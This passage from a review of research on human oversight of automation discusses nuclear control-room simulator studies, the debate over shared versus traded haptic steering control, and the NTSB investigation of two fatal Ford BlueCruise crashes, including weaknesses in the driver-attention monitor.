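| Failure rate | Value per hour if the operator chooses | Value per hour if the machine chooses and acts |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 hours | 20 | −220 |
| One in 500 hours | 36 | 36 |
| One in 1,000 hours | 38 | 68 |

The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of an unrecovered failure. If that cost were a hundred times higher, at 4 million, the break-even point would move to one failure in 50,000 hours. Engineers would also have trouble showing that a machine was that reliable. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 500 hours, they need about 1,500 hours of running without a failure. For one in 50,000, they need about 150,000 hours, or seventeen years of continuous operation for one machine.

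The break-even point is not very sensitive to the operator's alertness. Operators are likely to get worse at recovering as failures become rarer, which is Endsley's automation conundrum. But in this example they already fail to recover 80% of the time, so they have little room to get worse. Even if they never recovered, with the cost of a failure back at 40,000, the break-even point would move only from one failure in 500 hours to about one in 630.

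The calculation is harder for real machines. A machine that chooses actions can go wrong in more ways than one that only analyses, so the two designs may need different values of p. Designers also seldom know the chance of recovery, though researchers have tried to estimate the collisions on each side of the calculation for emergency steering. Recovery rates measured in students who have practised for an hour may be badly wrong for professionals.

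### How few of the participants were experts

Jamieson and Skraaning pressed this last point in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. In about twenty years of simulator studies of complex process control, they had found the standard models of little use for predicting what operators do. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had tested anyone other than students. Two of the four tested military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on a futuristic task that only partly overlapped with it. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

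The results from these four experiments look nothing like the average. More automation made no measurable difference to any of the controllers' results. In routine operation, the pilots did better with more automation, one of the two military groups did worse, and the other did neither better nor worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for predicting the effects of automation in complex workplaces, and they complained that the meta-analysis had not warned designers about this.

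They are right about the warning. But only one of the four experiments, the one with air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance. The evidence that experts escape the lumberjack effect was therefore also thin, though slightly stronger than the evidence that they suffer from it.

Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection is that a real plant may not have a degree of automation at all. They point out that several airlines trained pilots to think in terms of a simple ladder of levels and then gave it up. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, in combinations that don't form a ladder. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

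In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning also describe trying to measure the level of automation in a 1998 simulator study, in which experts had sorted six scenarios into high and low automation. The two researchers tried to reproduce the sorting by measuring how often the plant's automatic devices acted, how long they were active and how much the operators did by hand. Changing the formula could produce almost any classification of a scenario.

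This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to look up the right level of automation in a table. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim that people who choose the actions are more ready to take over, because we can usually tell who chose a particular action without assigning a number to the whole plant.

### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear operators. They used data from a 2002 experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. Crews carried out operating procedures either by hand or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation.

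Each scenario began with a routine test of the reactor's pressure relief valves, one of which stuck open. Some time later, a disturbance such as a leak or a failed pump activated the relief system. The reactor then shut down automatically, and the relief system opened again. Each time, the crew needed to close a second valve quickly to block off the stuck one, or the plant would cool too fast and lose coolant. This was far from obvious, and some crews never worked it out.

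Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and the crews' handling of the failure did not change. But according to the slides, operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop, and poorer cooperation with the automation, as its degree increased.

Two other studies in the slides are consistent with the main result. In one, at a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not affect awareness, workload or performance during failures. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone. In the other, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records for moments when crews had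 dropped out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, had experts review them, and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or gives bad advice. Their best argument is that the automation never failed. The broken valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system worked properly throughout. A crew with good automation may well deal with a broken valve better than a crew without it, just as a driver with working lane-keeping may cope better with a burst tyre.

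The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether more automation had brought a benefit to weigh against any drawback. With only eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a moderate difference in failure performance. The measure of awareness was also odd. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared their ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues observed, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed.

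They also thought the operators' own reports deserved more weight, since these addressed the out-of-the-loop problem directly and supported the prediction. That argument is weaker, because operators may dislike a new system for many reasons and there was no matching drop in their performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the criticism about the number of crews by adding two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which gave the analysis much more statistical power. They again found no effect on response time or task performance. They also thought it unfair to fault their awareness measure when the meta-analysis had counted various operator errors as signs of poor awareness. The experiment is decent evidence that licensed crews with a working procedure system deal with plant faults about as well as crews without one. But the procedure system never broke down, so even with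 the added data, we don't know whether the same crews would have struggled if it had skipped a step.

### What counts as an automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning argued that defining automation failure narrowly, as a breakdown of the automation itself, excludes much of what goes wrong in practice, while a broad definition that includes every misunderstanding between person and machine explains very little. They reviewed three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out. In such cases the automation may work as its programmers intended but act on bad information. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, for example, a faulty altimeter reading led the automatic throttle to cut the engines' thrust during the approach to Amsterdam.

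They sorted failures by mechanism. A component or program can break, so the crew loses a function. A function can keep running on false data or outside the conditions it was designed for. Or the machine can work properly in a mode the crew doesn't know about.

The journal published fifteen commentaries. One defender of the lumberjack effect conceded that the stuck valve was a realistic kind of failure but kept the other objections, and added that the crews must have been expecting a stuck valve after the first scenario and had no separate task competing for their attention. Jamieson and Skraaning flatly denied the last point, since the scenarios involved several plant problems at once. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argued instead that specialists in human factors should worry less about types of failure and more about whether the display lets the crew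 see what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and the result is still unsafe.

The dispute over definitions matters because different failures require different things of the operator. If the machine stops, the operator probably knows at once and mainly needs the skill to carry on by hand. The return-to-manual measure in the meta-analysis covers only that case. If the machine carries on with a false altitude, the operator has to notice that something is wrong before using that skill. People who keep hold of the controls might have an advantage in only one of these situations, and an experiment that uses only sudden breakdowns can't show which. Experiments on automated driving have also been narrow. A review of 164 of them, published as part of the 2024 exchange, found only two in which the automation failed because of a wider fault in the system around it.

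Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared different degrees of automation on a simulated steam generator. The best overall results came from high automation and from an arrangement in which the computer acts with the operator's consent. This agrees with the less controversial half of the lumberjack effect, that more automation helps when it works. The study leaves open how operators who have been giving their consent would manage after a failure.

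It is harder for an experiment to make failures as rare as they are in real work than to make the task realistic. Most experiments present several failures in one session, often at random, so participants soon learn to expect them. People tend to be poor at detecting the first failure of an automated system and better at detecting later ones. Averaging over several failures may therefore overstate how well an inattentive overseer would perform in practice. An operator in a working control room might meet a particular failure once in a career, with no earlier trial to learn from.

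## Steering a car together with the machine

A guided steering wheel tests the value of hands-on control more directly than anything in the control room, because the driver takes part in every turn. If carrying out an action helps people catch failures, it should help here. Researchers have studied such wheels for more than twenty years, mostly in driving simulators, and they still disagree about what the results mean.

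### A spring in the steering wheel

In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) define the term as an arrangement in which the position of the steering wheel directly steers the car, whether the driver, the machine or both are pushing on it. So the machine can't turn the car without moving the wheel under the driver's hands.

A typical system starts with a target path, such as the middle of the lane. Many times a second, a controller picks a point on that path slightly ahead of the car and calculates the steering-wheel angle that would take the car there. A motor then pulls the wheel towards that angle as a spring would:

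torque = K × (θₜ − θ)

Here θₜ is the target angle, θ is the wheel's actual angle, and K is the spring's stiffness. As the car drifts further off the path, the target angle moves further from the actual one, so the pull gets stronger.

The stiffness largely settles who prevails in a disagreement. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, built a simulator with weak guidance of 5.96 newton-metres per radian and strong guidance of 18.46. (A radian is about 57 degrees.) They also added a pull of 1.98 newton-metres per radian towards the centre, which imitates the effect of the tyres. If the driver applies a torque h, the wheel comes to rest where the three torques balance:

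θ = (K × θₜ + h) / (K + 1.98)

Suppose the automation misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle and sets its target 20 degrees (0.349 radians) to the left. The driver wants to go straight and applies 2 newton-metres of torque to the right, so h is −2. That is roughly enough to hold up a one-kilogram bag hung from the side of the steering wheel.

| Guidance | Wheel angle with hands off | Wheel angle if the driver pushes back with 2 N·m | Torque needed to keep the wheel straight |
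|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (5.96) | 15° left | 0.6° left | 2.1 N·m |
| Strong (18.46) | 18° left | 12.5° left | 6.4 N·m |

The same push nearly cancels the weak guidance, but with the strong guidance the wheel still turns most of the way to the target. These are resting positions, which a real wheel takes time to reach.

Abbink and colleagues call the spring's stiffness the level of haptic authority, and found that designers mostly chose it by trial and error. A stiffer spring helps more while the machine is right, but is harder to overrule. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) noted that the advantages over manual driving, such as better lane keeping and lower workload, are generally larger with higher torques.

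Drivers can always override the steering motor if designers keep its force below what a person can produce. They can also relax and let the wheel move, stiffen their arms against it, or actively give way. Some of these responses are reflexes, which are faster than a decision to take over.

### Abbink's case for sharing the wheel

In a set of opposing essays by De Winter and colleagues, Abbink argues for shared control, De Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for a settlement. Abbink blames the problems that Bainbridge described on the decision to trade control, not on automation as such. The same lane-finding software can steer in the driver's place or push on a wheel that the driver is also turning. Abbink thinks drivers should keep steering as long as the law and the carmaker hold them responsible for catching failures, but accepts that traded control is better once a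 company is prepared to take responsibility while its system is on.

On this view, drivers who feel the automation's pull stay aware of its limits and trust it neither too much nor too little. They stay practised because they never stop steering, and they respond quickly because they only have to push harder on a wheel they are already holding. Abbink compares this to riding a horse, where horse and rider learn each other's habits through the reins.

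Airlines have used traded control successfully for decades, but Abbink argues that they select their pilots, train them at length and put them in pairs, and that pilots usually have much more time than drivers to sort out a problem.

For evidence on ordinary driving, Abbink cites Mulder and colleagues (2012), who had 42 people steer round mild curves in a simulator. With guidance, their largest deviation from the lane centre was 11% smaller than when they steered alone, and they worked the wheel less. They also kept to the lane better than the guidance did on its own, and Abbink concludes that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. But the experimenters had deliberately kept this guidance gentle. De Winter points out that when they made it so stiff that a driver could hardly have overridden it, the automation steered more accurately than people did. The experiment also did not include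 traded control.

Flemisch and colleagues (2008) compared the two arrangements during a failure. Just before a curve, a simulated sensor failed without warning and left the driver to steer by hand. The drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been leaving the steering to the automation went off the road.

This striking difference fits the idea that people need to be carrying out the action to catch an error in time. A motor that stops helping may also be the kind of failure that suits shared control best, since a driver who is already turning the wheel can carry on. A machine that keeps steering towards the wrong place is a harder test of shared control.

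There is less evidence for the claims about awareness and practice. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that experiments had shown short-term benefits but had provided little evidence about trust, overreliance or skill retention over longer periods. In 2022, Petermeijer still found little evidence that physical contact with the wheel keeps drivers mentally engaged, so after months of use a driver might have both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

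### De Winter's case for trading it

De Winter builds on an objection that Sheridan raised in a 1995 paper on whether "human-centred automation" was an oxymoron or common sense. Sheridan argued that keeping a person in the loop is not necessarily a good idea, because people can be slow and unreliable. For this reason, operators of high-speed trains and nuclear power stations have to keep their hands off the controls in critical situations. A system that needs valid input from a person will go wrong when that person makes a mistake.

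Shared control should bring substantial benefits if it keeps the driver's errors, but De Winter finds the gains small. With guidance, drivers' average distance from the lane centre fell from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres on a narrow simulated road and from 23 to between 14 and 16 centimetres on a wider road. Automation can do this sort of lane keeping very accurately without help.

The drivers on the narrow road also drove faster with guidance, averaging 113.3 km/h against 105.7 km/h without it. That 7% increase in speed means about 15% more energy in a crash, which is too much added danger for a 1.3-centimetre gain in accuracy. The experimenters fixed this by fading the guidance out above a certain speed, though De Winter would rather fit a speed limiter. Speeding is not unique to shared control, since drivers in another simulator study also went faster with adaptive cruise control, a form of traded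 control.

A more distinctive problem is that the driver and the automation can apply conflicting torques to the steering wheel, for example when one starts to overtake while the other keeps to the lane. Software that predicts the driver's intentions can reduce these conflicts but can't eliminate them. De Winter notes that drivers gave relatively low trust ratings to commercial lane-keeping systems, partly because of discomfort, and drivers who switch a system off get no benefit from it. The system's torque can also be too faint to feel, for example when the car is already on its target path, so drivers can't tell by touch alone whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist shows this with status lights.

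Drivers can also come into conflict with the automation under traded control. Petermeijer and colleagues tested traded and shared control on a track, using the same control algorithm, which guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off, while those with shared control steered wider and felt the wheel resist. Both could annoy drivers, but in this test they preferred shared control.

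De Winter asks how often a sensor will fail completely at the worst possible moment, such as just before the curve, with a driver who doesn't understand the system's limits. Investigators study serious crashes closely, and manufacturers can then correct the faults they find. Abbink counters that carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technology in the United States between July 2021 and May 2022. That number is weak evidence about safety without the distance driven and a comparable figure for manual driving. De Winter cites the 1.35 million people who die on the roads each year, mostly through human error, but that figure has a similar weakness. Petermeijer observes that drivers are legally responsible for controlling the car, so they get the blame for almost any crash in which the vehicle worked as designed.

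### Whether guided drivers stay practised

De Winter also doubts that shared control preserves skill. Research on how people learn movements has found that physically guiding someone through a movement does not help them learn it and may make learning harder. A driver whose wheel always pulls towards the right line may never learn to find it.

In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 48 people on a simulated racetrack. Everyone drove eight laps unaided, did 25 training runs, took a ten-minute break, and then drove eight more laps unaided. One group trained without help, another had full steering assistance throughout training, and a third had steering assistance that faded as drivers improved and disappeared for the final training runs. The computer controlled the speed in every case.

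Drivers who trained with full assistance were scoring about 95 out of 100 by the end. Ten minutes later, without the assistance, they averaged 63, no better than people who had practised alone, who averaged 68. The group with fading assistance averaged 87 and completed every lap. Shen and colleagues concluded that constant assistance adds nothing to what people learn by themselves.

This is a warning against assuming that hands on the wheel are enough, but it applies less to ordinary shared control than it seems to. In ordinary shared control, drivers can always override the wheel. Here, at full assistance, the motor also cancelled any torque the drivers applied, so they held the wheel but had no influence on the steering. Drivers in the fading group did have to steer, and had to do more of the steering as they went on.

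The experiment also looked at people learning a new skill in an afternoon, so it can't show whether experienced drivers would lose their existing skill over years of gentle guidance. Abbink expects them to keep it, while De Winter suggests that frequent switching between guided and unguided steering could be worse for skill than traded control. Nobody has the long-term data to tell who is right.

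### A thousand emergencies

De Winter's best numbers come from the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Forty-eight young drivers steered a simulated car by hand at a constant 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane and stopped about one second ahead of the car, and the automation swerved to the left. For one group, the experimenters disconnected the steering wheel from the car, so the drivers could feel the manoeuvre but not affect it. The other two groups shared the steering with the automation, with either the strong or the weak guidance described above.

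The automation steered correctly around the first eight obstacles and then failed. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Collisions | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation steers correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Automation does nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
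| Automation swerves into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

De Winter used these results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and swerved into traffic in the other 1%. The expected number of collisions is

N = 1,000 × [r × a + (1 − r) × w]

where r is the automation's reliability, a is the share of cases that end in a collision when it is right, and w is the share when it is wrong. With weak guidance, that gives 990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8, or about 224 + 4 = 228 collisions. Strong guidance gives 46 + 9 = 55. Automation alone gives 10.

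Almost all the collisions with a driver in the loop therefore happen when the machine is right. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that startled drivers tend to fight a sudden swerve. They had told these drivers that the automation would always help, but some still seem to have resisted it. In the earlier *Who's the Boss?* (2019), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues compared shared steering with two kinds of takeover, one started by the driver with a button and the other by the automation to avoid a collision. De Winter quotes their observation that participants were often unwilling to let go of the wheel.

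The weak spring may also be partly to blame. With the driver's hands off, it would turn the wheel only about three-quarters of the way to a fixed target angle, whereas the computer sent the full steering angle directly to the disconnected car.

Reliability changes the ranking less than one might expect:

| Automation steers correctly | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
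| 99% of the time | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 50% | 500 | 461 | 301 |

Automation alone performs best until its reliability falls to about 73%, below which weak guidance is best. The best option also depends on how the automation fails. If it fails by doing nothing, strong guidance results in the fewest collisions when reliability is between roughly 58% and 84%.

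Those crossing points are uncertain because only eight drivers in each group experienced each kind of failure. Three collisions out of eight are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. This uncertainty hardly affects the total at 99% reliability, because failures are so rare, but at 75% it could easily reverse the order.

A bigger difficulty is that the wrong swerves in the experiment happened when there was no emergency. De Winter counts ten of them for every 990 emergencies that the automation handles correctly, but the number of wrong swerves need not depend on the number of emergencies. Real emergencies are rare, while the automation has to judge harmless scenes all the time and could raise a false alarm in any of them. Suppose that it handles 1,000 real emergencies perfectly and also makes F false swerves into traffic. Automation alone then results in F collisions, and weak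 guidance results in about 227 + 0.375 × F. The two are equal when F is about 363. If the system makes more than about one false swerve for every three real emergencies, weak guidance leads to fewer collisions because the driver can resist it. A manufacturer might well do much better than that, but we can't tell from a figure of 99% for emergencies.

The comparison also differs somewhat from the one in the debate. Drivers in the disconnected group could not intervene for about three seconds, so "automation alone" meant a car without a driver in control, rather than a supervised car whose driver could take the wheel. The drivers who shared control had steered by hand until the swerve began, without the continuous guidance that, according to Abbink, teaches people how the automation feels. Abbink also thought that systems which act only in emergencies, such as automatic braking, did not belong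 in the debate, and De Winter accused him of ruling out an inconvenient counterexample. The estimate is good evidence against sharing control during a one-second swerve, but it has little bearing on whether people should share the steering for the rest of the journey.

Other studies of last-moment steering have found similar results. In an experiment described in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it 21.2% of the time without haptic guidance and 15.2% with it, so guidance prevented fewer than a third of the collisions. *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* (Muslim and Itoh, 2018) discusses two ways to stop a driver from changing lanes into another car. Overriding the driver's steering was more effective, but making the wheel harder to turn was more acceptable to drivers.

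The results also show that a formal right to override can be of little use. Drivers with strong guidance told Bhardwaj and colleagues that they had recognised the wrong swerve but found it difficult to overpower the wheel in time. They hit the oncoming traffic in seven cases out of eight, despite having chosen the right response. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest varying the stiffness, so that the guidance is strong when the automation is confident and weak when it is not. That should work if the automation's confidence is low when it misreads the road, but it would make matters worse if its confidence is high.

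### Complexity and time to take over

Petermeijer thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different driving conditions. De Winter assumes automation that can handle most conditions or soon will, while Abbink assumes automation that regularly encounters situations it can't handle. Petermeijer proposes trading control where the environment is simple and sharing it where it is moderately complex.

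Much of the reasoning depends on how much time the driver has to take over. If the automation can predict when it will reach its limits, it can alert the driver early, and drivers who have plenty of time make few mistakes. Petermeijer's example is a Mercedes-Benz system that works on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h and gives ten seconds' notice. In city traffic, nobody can predict how much time drivers will have, so they should share control or at least keep their hands near the wheel. In the most complex settings, Petermeijer expects the drawbacks of even shared control to outweigh its benefits, and the driver would have to switch to manual steering. That switch is also a problem, because it comes just as the driving gets difficult.

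Petermeijer presents this as a hypothesis and drew its performance curves by hand rather than fitting them to data. The hypothesis is sensible but depends heavily on "complexity", which is harder to measure than time to take over. A junction that is simple for a driver may be hard for a camera, and the boundary between simple and complex moves whenever the software improves, as driverless taxis in city traffic show. Time to take over also explains why a carmaker might reasonably choose traded control for a traffic jam and shared control for a country road, using the same automation.

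### Newer experiments

To test the proposal, researchers need to compare the two arrangements with the same automation on a road it can't fully handle. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a winding two-way road. The car kept to 50 km/h and followed a prerecorded path. On every automated run, this path led the car into the side of a motorcycle unless the driver, who got no warning, steered away.

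Each driver tried both shared and traded control. In the traded version, the automation gave up control as soon as the driver applied more than a slight torque, and gradually took it back after the driver had relaxed for a second. In the failure involving the motorcycle, the automation kept steering towards it, whereas the failure before the curve left the wheel slack.

Drivers reacted much sooner with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also kept a longer minimum time to collision, by 0.35 standard deviations, and used less peak force. The researchers had expected less conflict between the driver's torque and the machine's, but found no clear difference. This result gives little support to De Winter's worry about conflicting torques or to the hope that sharing control makes steering more harmonious.

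The reaction times call for some caution. George and colleagues counted a reaction from the moment the driver's torque opposed the automation's with shared control, but from the moment the driver took authority with traded control. With shared control, someone holding the wheel firmly may register as opposing the machine almost at once, without having noticed the motorcycle. The longer time to collision is better evidence because it reflects where the car went, but that effect was modest.

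These drivers also had reason to expect failures, because the experimenters had told them that the automation might misdetect objects and steer into a collision, and it did so on all eight automated runs. They had no chance to become complacent, and complacency is what shared control is supposed to prevent. The traded-control system also lacked the alerts that a production car might have. The study supports Abbink's claim about quick responses among people who are already alert, but it does not settle the harder claim about awareness.

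Drivers who felt more in control tended to react later. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. If so, designers can't judge a machine-guided steering wheel by asking drivers whether they feel in control.

In *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control*, Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) also reported better safety and acceptance with shared control, both when overtaking with poor visibility and in evasive steering. They tested only eight drivers. They compared shared control only with driving without it, so their results don't show whether trading control would have been better.

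### Cars that tolerate steering

Some production cars already let the driver and the machine share the steering to a limited extent. For *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024), Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial driving automation. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's lane centring stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, whereas Tesla's and General Motors' switched off. The researchers call the design that stays on "cooperative".

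Most owners of all four makes believed that their system stayed on when they turned the wheel. Tesla and General Motors owners who believed this were wrong, and might expect steering help that is no longer there.

The design still seemed to make some difference. Mueller and colleagues showed owners videos of their own make of car on a motorway, first on an open road and then passing a pickup truck with a trailer. In one video the truck was driving on the lane line, and in another it had been swerving in and out of its lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of their lane. When the truck was there, they were also 40% to 48% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel.

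These are relative differences in what people said they would do. Few owners of any make, between 3% and 11%, said they would have no hands on the wheel. People chose their own cars, and those who like to steer may have picked a system that lets them. The researchers adjusted for what owners said they would do without automation or how often they normally drove hands-free, but that can't remove every difference between Nissan and Tesla buyers.

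Even the cooperative systems fall well short of what Abbink has in mind. They let the driver steer but do not depend on it, and Ford's allows hands-free driving on some roads. On a long straight motorway, there is little steering to share beyond tiny adjustments of the wheel. Many owners seem content to leave the steering to the system. In each group, 66% to 76% said they preferred to let the system handle things on its own, while only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved in the steering.

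## Hands-free highway driving and the Ford BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise offers roughly what most of those owners said they wanted. On highways that Ford has mapped in detail, it steers and controls the speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. This is partial driving automation with traded control, so the driver stays responsible for hazards but may have nothing to do for a long time on a quiet highway.

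In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) about a week apart, killing three people in total. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or swerved before impact.

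### What the car leaves to the driver

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Drivers can use it hands-free at up to 80 mph. Above that speed, it switches to a mode in which they must hold the wheel. This mode works at up to 113 mph and on most roads with clear lane markings.

Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention this limit.

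Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but only when the combined camera and radar data give the highest of six confidence levels. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that level for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed.

At night, between 65 and 80 mph, the driver was almost the only safeguard against hitting a stopped car in the lane. Drivers had little chance of learning this from experience, because their car reliably slowed for moving traffic. They could therefore judge the system accurately in ordinary traffic and still trust it far too much to handle a stopped car, the most important hazard.

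### How the camera judges attention

A camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. The software divides the driver's view into zones, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central touchscreen and the footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds straight, the car gives a visual warning and a chime, though the chime comes three seconds later if the driver is looking at the instruments. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph (10 km/h) or to a stop.

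The weak point is the reset, because a 0.2-second glance at the windscreen is normally enough to restart the five-second count. A driver could look down for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, while watching the road for 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car covers more than 500 feet (about 160 metres) during each look down.

The monitor was also not designed to detect drowsiness or intoxication. Another Ford feature checks a driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it works only when the driver is steering. So when BlueCruise takes over the steering, it removes a source of evidence about the driver's condition, just when that condition is harder to judge.

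### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on a straight, lit stretch of Interstate 10. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane, and investigators could not establish why. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on.

The Ford's driver was a 44-year-old man who had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. Police found no sign of intoxication. He was following directions on the central touchscreen to a charging station. The monitor warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. In the last five seconds, he alternated between the screen and the road, looking at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

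He had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. The second warning came when the Honda was still almost 900 feet away. A driver who took two seconds to respond and then braked as hard as a dry road allows, at about 1 g, would need roughly 400 feet to stop from 75 mph, or a little under four seconds of travel at that speed. The warning came early enough, and he must have looked up to clear it, but by five seconds before impact he was looking at the screen again. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

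His glances at the road may have been too short for him to tell that the Honda was stationary, especially as he had no reason to expect a stopped car. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people watched brief clips of driving. They could spot most hazards in under half a second when half the clips contained one, but missed 57% of them when only one clip in a hundred did. Quick checks are therefore less useful for supervising a reliable system, because its failures are rare.

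A woman driving ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time. Her car had no cruise control, so she was driving entirely by hand. But she was also about to leave the highway, which gave her another reason to be alert, so comparing her with the Ford driver is weak evidence about the effect of automation.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95, in a work zone where the speed limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, and both men died.

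The Ford's 23-year-old driver had been drinking. Investigators estimated from a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of impact, compared with a legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis at some point. She switched to hands-free mode less than a minute and a half before impact, and the monitor warned her once, 26 seconds before the crash.

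For the last five seconds, the monitor recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road. But a picture from the same camera showed her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a man of similar height in the same model of car and had him hold a phone there. Whenever he looked at the phone, the software recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera sits below the top of the wheel and faces the driver, so it has no view of what is between the driver's eyes and the road.

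This car also recorded what its sensors detected. Two seconds before impact, they were tracking a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. They then registered nothing in the lane for over a second. They detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, but only at the lowest confidence level, and emergency braking required the highest. The software requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

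| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Time the stopped car was in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if the Genesis blocked the view |
| Warnings to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Monitor's rating in the last 5 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or swerving by driver or car | None | None |

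### Overreliance, speed and Ford's reply

The NTSB attributed both crashes to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, combined with alcohol in Philadelphia. The evidence for overreliance is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver was sober, knew the system, and looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. People also look at navigation screens when driving by hand, but someone steering at 75 mph could hardly look away for that long without drifting out of the lane.

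It is harder to tell what the automation contributed to the Philadelphia crash, because drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without automation. The way the driver seems to have held her phone suggests that she was relying on the car, and perhaps that she knew how to avoid its warnings. But nobody interviewed her about BlueCruise, and the investigators could not establish how well she knew it.

Speed mattered in the Philadelphia crash whether the driver or BlueCruise was steering. At 45 mph, the Elantra would have been in view for almost eight seconds, and the Ford's warning and braking systems would have had a better chance of working. Ford fitted a version of cruise control that reads speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. They could also set it as much as 20 mph above the limit, so even with it on, the car could have been doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone.

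Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. The NTSB criticised this option because it removes a layer of protection when the driver may be paying less attention. The criticism is fair, but it does not explain either crash, since emergency braking was on in both cars and did not activate.

The agency made six new recommendations, none of which it has the power to enforce:

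- It asked Ford to make its monitors count repeated short distractions, tell a look at the road from a look at a phone, and give warnings sooner.
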